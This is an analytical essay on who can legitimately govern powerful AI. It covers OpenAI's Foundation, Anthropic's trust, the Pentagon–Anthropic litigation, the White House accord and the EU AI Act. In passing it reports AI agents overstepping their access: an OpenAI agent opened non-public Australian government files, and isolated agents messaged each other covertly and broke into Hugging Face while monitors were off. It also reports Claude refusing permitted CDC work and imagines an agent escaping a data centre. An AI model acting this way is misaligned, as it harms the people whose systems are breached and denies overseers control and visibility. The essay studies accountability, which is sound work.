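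Supporters of a single project can reply that competition is a poor safeguard against this sort of danger. Companies in a race have a reason to skimp on testing, and a second dangerous model doesn't protect anyone from the first. A joint project could rely on internal checks instead. Governments that distrust each other could each send inspectors, who would have more reason than a company's board to expose mistakes, and a training run or release could require the consent of several of those governments.

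The reply is fairly persuasive about safety, but it depends on who the members are. The United States and its closest allies might overlook each other's faults. If the project included China, members would watch each other more closely but have more serious disputes about espionage. Inspectors also need to understand the models, and according to the panel, most countries can't assess a frontier model. Many members would therefore vote on releases with little more to go on than the project's own reports.

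An outside evaluator would help with this. It would need its own staff and computing power, access to the project's models, and the authority to stop a release, and it should answer to someone other than the project's council. The General Assembly could appoint the evaluator's leaders much as it appointed the panel. If the evaluator failed, members of a centre like CERN or a consortium like Intelsat could still leave and support a rival. The exclusive project would have no rival, so governments should have the evaluator working before they agree to any moratorium.

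## Companies that say they build AI for humanity

OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* says the company's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity", and Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Both companies therefore claim to act for the people their AI affects, who had no part in choosing either company.

In a television interview in November 2025, Anderson Cooper of CBS asked Amodei, "Who elected you and Sam Altman?" Amodei answered, "No one. Honestly, no one," as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*. He also said he was deeply uncomfortable that a few people at a few companies were making these decisions.

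The head of a carmaker is unelected too, but carmakers have to meet government safety standards. Congress had passed no law requiring AI developers to test their products for safety, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. This left the companies largely to police themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to address the problem by giving some control to people who are supposed to put the mission ahead of profit. These people run a charity at OpenAI and a trust at Anthropic.

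### What OpenAI's foundation controls

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. It later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. It dropped that part of the plan after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. In October 2025 both officials agreed not to object to a revised plan.

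Charity law gave a state official a say in OpenAI's recapitalization. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kathy Jennings, elected by the voters of a state of about one million people, was therefore the legal representative of about eight billion. That mandate is strange, but she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could at least obstruct something OpenAI wanted.

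The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation. The business is OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which means it has to pursue a stated mission as well as make money. OpenAI's *Our structure* says the Foundation owned 26% of the business when the deal closed, a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft owned roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors owned the remaining 47%. The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

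An owner with 26% could normally be outvoted. The Foundation controls the business anyway through a special class of shares, called Class N, and through other terms in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement between Bonta and OpenAI:

- Only the Foundation can appoint the directors of the business, and it can also remove them.
- The business needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell major assets or create new shares that vote on directors.
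- On safety and security, the directors of the business may consider only the mission, and must ignore the financial interests of shareholders.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that passes the company's own risk thresholds.

OpenAI also accepted duties towards Bonta's office. It must give him 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a change of mission, a loss of its Class N rights or a move out of California. Senior staff must be available to meet his officials every quarter, and the business must publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission. A San Francisco court settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone. By contrast, no outsider can take the UN or the Forum to court over their partnership.

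The agreement still leaves OpenAI some ways out. The Foundation can give up its Class N shares if its board decides to. Bonta would receive notice of a change of control, but the memorandum doesn't give him a veto, so he would probably have to find grounds in charity law to stop it. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's original plan, also points out that the Foundation's right to dismiss directors is "non-exclusive". If shareholders removed a director, the Foundation would choose the replacement, but a director who had annoyed investors might still fear losing the job.

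### Directors who oversee themselves

The Foundation's board has 11 members, and nine of them also sit on the board of the business, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company. If the Foundation needed to dismiss the whole board of the business, those nine would be voting on their own dismissal. The two members who are not on both boards are Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined on 9 September 2026. Christiano's appointment met a requirement for a second such director about six weeks before the deadline.

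OpenAI says that the overlap avoids "fragmented governance". This argument has some merit, because a separate board would know only what the business chose to tell it. But Kolter attends the business's board meetings as an observer and receives the same information as its directors, so a person can evidently be well informed without sitting on both boards.

Some directors also have commercial ties. Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Customers may know better than anyone how well a product works, but they also have a reason to want the next version soon.

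The Foundation gets richer as the business grows. By December 2026 it had become the largest charity in the United States, with $167 billion, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). If the safety committee held back a model for six months, the Foundation might have less to spend on medical research, which is also a way of benefiting humanity. The directors of the business are not allowed to consider shareholders' losses in such a case, but that rule is hard to enforce because a director who wanted to protect the share price could always give another reason.

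The campaigner Robert Weissman, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter has since provided some evidence, testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its requests for more data had held up others. He said nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain, which reports the testimony, finds it encouraging but notes that the details are missing. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the delays prevented something dangerous or were only procedural.

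### The board that dismissed Altman

The nonprofit once tried to impose its will and failed. On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave almost no details.

OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, but it depended on the company's investors and employees. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and many of them stood to gain from a share sale that the crisis had put in doubt. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him gave up their seats.

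A law firm later reviewed the episode and concluded that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI published a summary of the review but not the full report, much as the Forum did with its inquiry into Schwab.

The board also lost support it needed by explaining so little, so the episode does not show that formal powers are worthless once enough money is involved. Employees were weighing a vague sentence about candour against their colleagues and their shares, and a detailed account might have persuaded some of them to stay. The directors may have had legal reasons for saying less than they knew.

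A Foundation board that dismissed a chief executive today would face owners with far more at stake than in 2023. It would also have advantages that the 2023 board lacked, including a written rule that only the mission counts on safety questions, and two attorneys general with a recognised interest in the outcome. But the attorneys general can't make engineers stay, so it is unclear whether these advantages would be enough.

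### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023. The company chose the first five trustees, who serve one-year terms, and the trustees choose their successors. The arrangement is meant to keep trustees from having a financial interest in the company.

The trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, that lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. The number it can elect grows with time and with the money the company has raised, and Anthropic said that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. It elected its first director, Jay Kreps of the software company Confluent, in 2024, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Christiano, one of the original trustees, now sits on the board of OpenAI's Foundation, which suggests that these companies choose their overseers from quite a small group of people.

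A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority increases as the trust gains power. Anthropic called these provisions failsafes, and there is a reasonable case for them, since nobody had tried this exact structure before and trustees who appoint their own successors could turn out to be incompetent or eccentric. But investors are most likely to agree to weaken the trust when it is costing them money, which may be when it is serving its purpose. The 2023 announcement didn't give the percentages, so readers couldn't judge how hard it would be for shareholders to change the trust.

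Enforcement is also left to private parties. The company can enforce the trust's terms, and so can shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. The people around the world whom the trust is supposed to benefit can't, and the trust's terms don't let an official do so on their behalf.

| | OpenAI's Foundation | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses its members | Its existing board | The trustees, after Anthropic chose the first five |
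| Directors of the business it elects | All of them | A growing number, up to a majority |
| Its financial interest | 26% of the business at closing, plus a warrant | None intended |
| Who can give up or weaken its control | Its own board | A supermajority of shareholders |
| Public official who negotiated its terms | The attorneys general of Delaware and California | None |

The Foundation has more formal power than Anthropic's trustees, and outsiders have more ways to enforce its duties. Anthropic's trustees are better separated from the business they oversee, but they depend on shareholders not to use the failsafe. Members of both bodies choose their own successors, as the Forum's trustees now do.

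### What a stock market listing would change

Both companies are preparing to sell shares to the public. The offerings should be among the largest ever, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). American stock exchanges let listed companies keep special shares. But a prospectus would have to explain who elects the directors, so the public should learn more about Anthropic's trust than the company has volunteered.

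A stock market listing might make the trust harder to overrule. Small shareholders often don't vote, which makes a supermajority of all shares difficult to assemble, though a few large funds could still supply much of it. But the trust's power would probably become harder to use. If directors elected by the trust voted to delay a model, the share price might fall immediately, reducing the savings of employees whose cooperation the directors needed, and shareholders might sue.

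Anthropic already faces such pressure. Rogelberg quotes Amodei as saying in February 2026 that the company was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure". Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who resigned that month, wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and in the organisation, how hard it is to let values govern actions.

A listing of OpenAI would raise a different question about each of the Foundation's powers. The right to appoint directors comes with the Class N shares, which the business can't weaken without the Foundation's approval. The safety committee's right to approve or block the business's safety decisions depends on a separate contract, which OpenAI has not published. Not For Private Gain calls on the company to confirm that both rights will survive. The contract deserves more attention than it gets, because a future dispute over what counts as a "safety and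 security" decision would probably depend on its wording.

### What outsiders could find out in 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal, and a parliamentary hearing followed on 6 October. Australia is a good test of accountability to outsiders because its voters didn't choose OpenAI's directors or the attorneys general who negotiated with them, and its government never agreed to take part in the company's experiments.

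Australian parliamentary committees can usually summon witnesses and demand documents. Refusing can be a contempt of parliament, for which either house may impose up to six months in prison on a person or a fine of up to 25,000 Australian dollars on a company. A summons has little practical effect on an executive who stays in San Francisco, and the fine is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. A committee also can't order OpenAI to test its agents differently, which would take a law or a regulator.

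The company can still be questioned in public at a hearing, and the most important questions are when it learned what its agent had done and when it told the government. Officials can't close a security hole they don't know about, and the break-in at Hugging Face showed that they can't rely on a company to notice in time.

Not For Private Gain has assembled the dates of that incident, largely from what OpenAI and its researchers disclosed. Agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages since 12 May, which a team at OpenAI noticed but didn't understand the significance of. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to a security evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. The company repaired it and resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face came soon afterwards. OpenAI took a week to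 realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and gone to the police. OpenAI made its announcement on 21 July.

The campaign concludes that the break-in was foreseeable and avoidable. That's a little easy to say afterwards, since a large laboratory must see many odd events that come to nothing. But OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read its models' reasoning were not running on these evaluations, which is harder to excuse. OpenAI has put the safety committee in charge of overseeing its investigation. It's not known whether the committee heard about the earlier warnings, but if it did, it is overseeing an inquiry into its own conduct.

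California doesn't have to rely on the committee. Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, in early October. He said developers who enable cyberattacks "can and should be held legally accountable", according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Separately, since June, 42 state attorneys general have been investigating the company's treatment of users, data and children, as Stan (2026) reports in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*.

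OpenAI didn't invite these investigations and can't call them off. They come closer to meeting Bovens's conditions than anything inside the company, because the investigators can demand information, question the answers and go to court. Australians may benefit from what Bonta discovers, but they can't make him look into the files on their government's portal.

### Requests for outside checks

Some of the pressure for outside checks has come from inside the industry. In July 2026 employees asked for them in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

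The idea resembles bank supervision. American regulators keep examiners at the largest banks all year to inspect the books before a crisis. Evaluators inside an AI company could likewise have asked in June why agents were sending each other messages. Unlike a bank, however, an AI company can remove its evaluators.

The companies' other conduct gives mixed evidence of how much they want to be checked. Chesterman observes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory while opposing any specific proposal. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed the voluntary White House accord, which includes a promise to work with independent auditors. He and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Reuters reports the group is trying to influence at least 48 congressional races. OpenAI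 says the donation was personal, and the New York Times reported that the couple backed out of giving another $25 million.

Anthropic has spent $20 million on the other side, through a group that favours regulation. The spending fits what Amodei says in public, but it also means that a company is paying to influence who writes its rules. LeCun has accused Anthropic of frightening legislators so that they will regulate open source competitors out of existence. Even someone who thinks he's wrong about the motive might prefer that neither company were funding the debate over regulation.

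OpenAI's written safety policies reveal something about the value of a voluntary promise. Its Preparedness Framework says how it will decide whether a model is safe to release. In May 2026 it published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European rules. Not For Private Gain compared the two:

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
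|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | OpenAI will work with them | OpenAI "may" ask for their input |
| Models used only inside the company | Covered | Largely not covered |
| Models with critical capabilities | Development stops | No such commitment |
| Legal penalty for breaking it | None under California's AI safety law | Penalties under that law |

OpenAI makes its stronger promises in the document it can violate with fewer consequences. This needn't be cynical, since any cautious lawyer would advise a company to promise less where a court might enforce its promises. But it is a reason to give less weight to the company's voluntary statements.

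OpenAI has already fallen behind on its voluntary document. The document calls for a review at least once a year, yet OpenAI had not updated it since April 2025. It was also supposed to set out safeguards for models with critical capabilities before OpenAI had such a model, but OpenAI rated its model Astra critical for cyber operations while those safeguards were still unwritten. To its credit, OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra and promised in August to revise the document.

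By December 2026, the clearest results came from OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general. The Foundation had its second separate director weeks before the deadline, and the safety committee had used its power to delay models. The first yearly report on the mission was due around the end of October. The attorneys general can ask what happened to each of these commitments. The companies made their pledges of embedded evaluators on their own, so it is up to them to say when they have kept them.

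### Whether a company can invite its own accountability

There is a serious case for checks by outside evaluators whom a company invites in. Once they have access, they can start work long before a legislature has agreed on a definition of AI. If they could publish their findings, a company that ignored them would have to explain itself to customers, investors and the press. Expelling them would bring bad publicity, an informal consequence that Bovens accepts as part of accountability.

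When CBS asked Amodei whether Anthropic's caution was "safety theater", he said that people could verify some of it now, while some of it would depend on the future. Outside evaluators could do much of the verifying.

The main difficulty is that a company that hires a checker can also decline to rehire it. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Andersen approved accounts that concealed enormous debts, and both firms collapsed soon afterwards. Auditors already had a legal duty to be independent. AI evaluators have fewer rules to protect them and few possible clients, so an evaluator that offended two or three companies might have no clients left.

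A company also controls what its own people may tell outsiders. In 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers after accusing them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies. This may be true, because details of a security flaw can do damage in the wrong hands. But OpenAI has not said what the information was, so outsiders can't tell whether it was protecting the public or itself. An embedded evaluator who needed the company's permission to speak could end up in much the same position.

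A check that a company agreed to can still hold it accountable, but how easily the company can end the check once it becomes inconvenient matters more. OpenAI agreed to California's memorandum after months of negotiation, and it can no longer leave without the attorney general's consent. If a company can quietly dismiss an evaluator before he has reported anything, he is only giving advice. The advice may be excellent, and the company may follow it, but by Bovens's definition the company has only volunteered information.

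A few contract terms would change this. Evaluators should be able to report a serious finding to a regulator without the company's permission, so that they can raise it without publicizing security details. The contract should run for several years, and a company that wanted to end it early should have to notify a public official and explain why. The regulator also needs the power to act on the findings, as Bonta may have over a company in California. An Australian minister would need either a similar agreement with OpenAI or a law that the company would have to take seriously.

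## National governments as the legitimate actor

Many people would rather see governments than companies in charge of powerful AI, partly because a government can pass laws that bind companies, such as one making OpenAI answer to an Australian minister. Governments already run armies, prisons and tax offices. People in democracies mostly accept this, even under leaders they voted against, because voters can dismiss a government, legislatures can question it and courts can rule against it. On this view, an elected government may hold powerful AI as it holds other dangerous things, such as bombers.

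The comparison works only if the same checks reach AI. An election every few years is too blunt to settle whether an agency may use a particular system on particular people, so three further conditions have to hold:

1. A law authorises the use. Australia's Robodebt scheme ran for about four years before the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful.
2. The legislature can see the use. In 2013 many members of the US Congress said they had learned from the press that the government was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk.
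3. A court can stop the use, which requires somebody with the right to sue and enough evidence to do it.

Courts can manage this even when they understand little about the software. Rost describes how Wisconsin's Supreme Court dealt with COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. The court couldn't verify the method because the maker kept it as a trade secret. It let judges keep using the program but required written warnings about its limits and barred them from treating its score as decisive. These rules do constrain how judges use the program, although defendants still can't inspect it.

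### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

COMPAS is a simple statistical model, and a defendant at least knows that a judge has used it. Military and intelligence uses of frontier models are much harder to check. In 2026 they led to an open conflict between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

The fullest account is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The terms for military users always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and kills people without a human deciding. The Pentagon knew of these prohibitions when it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

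That autumn it asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it did not, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential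 to it.

Amodei publicly refused on the 26th. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth also forbade any company that does business with the military to have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even for work unrelated to the military. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

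### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, and it won one case and lost the other.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, by Judge Rita Lin | 25 September 2026, by two judges to one |
| Whom the law covers | An "adversary" who may sabotage a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate it |
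| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Lack of a hearing beforehand | Violated Anthropic's rights | Made no difference to the outcome |
| What the ruling allows | Other agencies may use Claude, and contractors may deal with Anthropic | The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and contracts |

Lin based her finding of retaliation largely on the government's own documents. The Pentagon's entire rationale was a four-page memo that cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason to distrust the company. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who wrote the memo, emailed Amodei two days later to say they were "very close" to a deal. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Lin did, however, reject Anthropic's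 claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers.

According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the appeals court's majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law concerns what a company does, whatever its motives. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a future version would refuse something the military needed. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented and did not think the law covers a contractor that is upfront about its restrictions.

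Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) attributes the split to the wording of the two laws. That explains the different definitions of a supply chain risk, but the courts also drew opposite conclusions about the Pentagon's motive from the same events. The appeals court has a point about the timing, because Hegseth threatened the designation over the contract term two days before Amodei's public statement. But newspapers had already been covering the dispute for weeks, and it's hard to believe that a memo complaining about the press had nothing to do with speech. A ban on all commercial dealings also frightens other suppliers far more than it protects military systems.

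Both rulings remained in force as winter began. The Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own work, while the rest of the government is free to use it. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had still not decided when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

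### The case against a supplier's veto

Hegseth said that the president and the American people would decide what their armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". Many people who dislike Hegseth would accept that principle. If every supplier attached its own moral rules, what the military could do would depend on which firms had won its contracts. Anthropic's limits appeal to people who worry about surveillance, but another supplier's might not. In 2022, Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on his Starlink satellite service near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. Anyone who thinks Musk should not have made that decision needs a reason why Amodei should be able to set limits on military use.

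Soldiers also need to know that their equipment will work. The America First Policy Institute, a group close to Trump, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that courts should review claims about national security. But it objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by reserving control over lawful military uses. Michael said Anthropic had told him in December 2025 that officials could telephone to request an exception, an arrangement that would work poorly during a missile attack. Claude has refused government work before. In 2025 its ordinary commercial version rejected some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

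The Pentagon also says it has no intention of using Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. In its view, accepting the limits would concede authority to a company for no practical benefit. But the same statement can support Anthropic, since a customer gives up little by promising not to do something it never plans to do.

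These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from another company, but weaker reasons to call Anthropic's position a veto, because the government can still act without a company that declines to sell on certain terms. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The limits on use were only promises in a contract, and Lin found no sign that Anthropic could shut off or alter a model once the military had installed it, or see what soldiers typed into it.

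The remaining worry is that the Pentagon, which tests each new model before using it, could miss a hidden behavior in the next version of Claude. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May. This is a sensible reason for caution about any frontier model, including those of companies that signed the Pentagon's terms without complaint.

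### The case against "all lawful uses"

Winning an election entitles a president to carry out the laws and act within them, but Congress makes them. A clause that permits every lawful use respects this division less than it seems to, because it also permits whatever Congress hasn't yet thought to forbid, which can be a lot when a technology is new.

Surveillance is the clearest example. American agencies have bought phone location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. People used to be fairly well protected because nobody had time to go through the movements of millions. A model could analyze all of this data, match it with other records, and list everyone who attended a protest, along with their employers and the friends they visited afterwards. Each step might be legal, but no legislature has voted to let the government combine them.

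The main American limit on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Pentagon wrote this rule for itself and can change it. No international treaty bans such weapons, and Chesterman observes that many governments have quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of them because they sympathise with its cause.

Congress could fill these gaps if it knew about them. One of Hegseth's designations of Anthropic relied on a 2010 law that required him to explain to congressional committees why milder measures wouldn't be enough. Lin found that his letters didn't describe any milder measure he had considered. If committees can't get a full explanation of a purchasing decision, they will probably struggle to learn how the military uses Claude in secret.

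Courts would struggle too. Lin could act within weeks because Anthropic knew what the government had done to it and could afford lawyers, but people under secret surveillance usually don't know they are being watched. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge that journalists, lawyers and human rights groups had brought against a surveillance law, because they couldn't show that the government was monitoring them. No court decided in either of the Anthropic cases whether the two disputed uses would be lawful.

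One reply is that a company is the wrong body to fill gaps in the law, and the dispute supports this view. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, so whatever protection Anthropic's contract had given now depended on another company's terms. Anthropic could also have dropped its limits at any time, as it had just dropped most of the others. Its ban on mass surveillance covered Americans but not people of other nationalities.

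The limits therefore belong in a statute. Until Congress passes one, companies' ability to refuse to take part matters. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that a leader is restrained by the people who might refuse to cooperate, and suppliers are among them. The government lost nothing it was entitled to when Anthropic said no. If it had succeeded in ruining the company for doing so, the next supplier would have been much less likely to refuse even a plainly illegal order.

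### The White House accord

Amodei signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September 2026, four days after the appeals court upheld his company's exclusion from the Pentagon. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*, the other signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. That day Trump also ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows.

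The companies agreed to assess the risks of their models and run internal checks on what the models can do and how they behave. They would work with independent auditors to check whether the systems do what their designers intended. They would also try to make sure that their tools don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text quoted in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. This last request was reasonable, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had broken into other organisations' computers over the summer.

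Signing was voluntary and the accord appears to have no legal force, so nobody can sue a company simply for ignoring it. Congress didn't vote on it. The accord may have some indirect effect, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has long treated a broken public promise about privacy as a deceptive practice. The FTC could try the same argument about broken promises on audits. A company could answer that the promises are too vague to break, and it might well be right.

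Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate the government's work on AI. Its head is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. The other members are Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, who called Anthropic hostile in a memo. Michael will now help coordinate the government's dealings with all the AI companies, including Anthropic, which he thinks nobody should trust.

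Clayton has relevant experience. He told the Wall Street Journal that banking and securities regulators had worked out models of risk with the industry, and that his group would examine existing law and consider what Congress could do. But he also oversees intelligence agencies that would be among the main users of AI for surveillance. The Senate held a hearing on his intelligence post in July, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump used a social media post to give him the separate job of leading the Force.

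The Force has no announced role in enforcing the accord. It is supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, it has 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities and the role of the federal government. The report would be due in early February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. The Force isn't known to have published anything by December. Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI, so a report that recommended a law might not persuade him.

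### Europe's statutory powers

The European Union passed a law, which was a slower process. The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and ministers from the member states adopted it that May. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and include Claude and GPT.

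The Commission can demand documents from a company, test its model, and require it to reduce a serious risk. If that fails, it can restrict the model or take it off the European market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion in sales, the maximum would be $1.2 billion, a stronger incentive to comply than the fine an Australian parliamentary committee can threaten.

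A company that disagrees can go to the EU's courts, which may cancel, lower or raise a fine. Businesses that build products on a model can complain formally about its maker. Ordinary people have less access. They can complain to a national authority about a breach of the Act, but they would find it very hard to sue the Commission for leaving a dangerous model on sale. Their best hope is their member of the European Parliament. The Parliament can question the Commission and dismiss it by a two-thirds vote.

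On paper, this comes much closer to meeting the three conditions than the American accord does. In December 2026 the Commission's powers were only four months old. It took two years to issue its first fine under a similar law on social media, so a fine this early would be surprising. It can also request information from a company without telling the public, and companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. Rost graded the Act's accountability as "strained" before these powers took effect, and there is little evidence yet on whether he should change the grade.

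The Act also doesn't cover the area where the American dispute arose. It exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because member states insisted on keeping control of those matters. If the French army asked a supplier for a model without limits on autonomous weapons, the Commission could do nothing about that use, and the checks would have to come from French law and the French parliament.

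### People who had no vote

About 77 million people voted for Trump in 2024, just under 1% of the world's population. A government's duty to the other 99% doesn't depend on their votes. It's widely accepted that a country shouldn't let serious harm spread beyond its borders, such as pollution from a smelter or radiation from a reactor. But foreigners can't vote a government out for neglecting this duty, and they often have no standing in its courts.

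In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI. Talks between only two governments have considerable advantages. These two countries have most of the leading computing power, and two governments can talk more easily than all the UN's members can. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after nearly going to war over missiles in Cuba, made everyone safer, including the countries that were not connected to it.

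Agreements between two leading powers can also protect their lead. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which they and three other countries could keep their nuclear weapons and all other members agreed not to acquire any. That may have been the best bargain available, and most countries signed it. A similar agreement on AI might prevent disasters but leave Indonesia, which would have had no part in the negotiations, permanently dependent on American or Chinese models.

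At the least, the two governments owe other countries a warning when a dangerous AI incident occurs. After the explosion at Chernobyl in 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until a Swedish power station detected the radiation. Within months, governments had agreed a convention that obliges a country to notify any state that a nuclear accident might affect. An AI agent that escapes from a data centre in Texas can reach a hospital's computers in Nairobi faster than a radioactive cloud could travel there. If Washington and Beijing tell each other about such an incident, they could send the same notice to other governments, after removing details that would help attackers.

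China says it wants to include those countries. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it argued that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system, and that developing countries should have a larger say in the rules. It opposes exclusive groups and technological barriers, by which it partly means American limits on selling it advanced chips. In 2024 it led a resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, which the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus. A year later it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai.

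This claim is based on the equality of states, and it doesn't fail just because China benefits from it. China is right that most countries have had little say in AI rules so far. An official in Lagos may reasonably prefer an offer of training and cheap models to a lecture about values.

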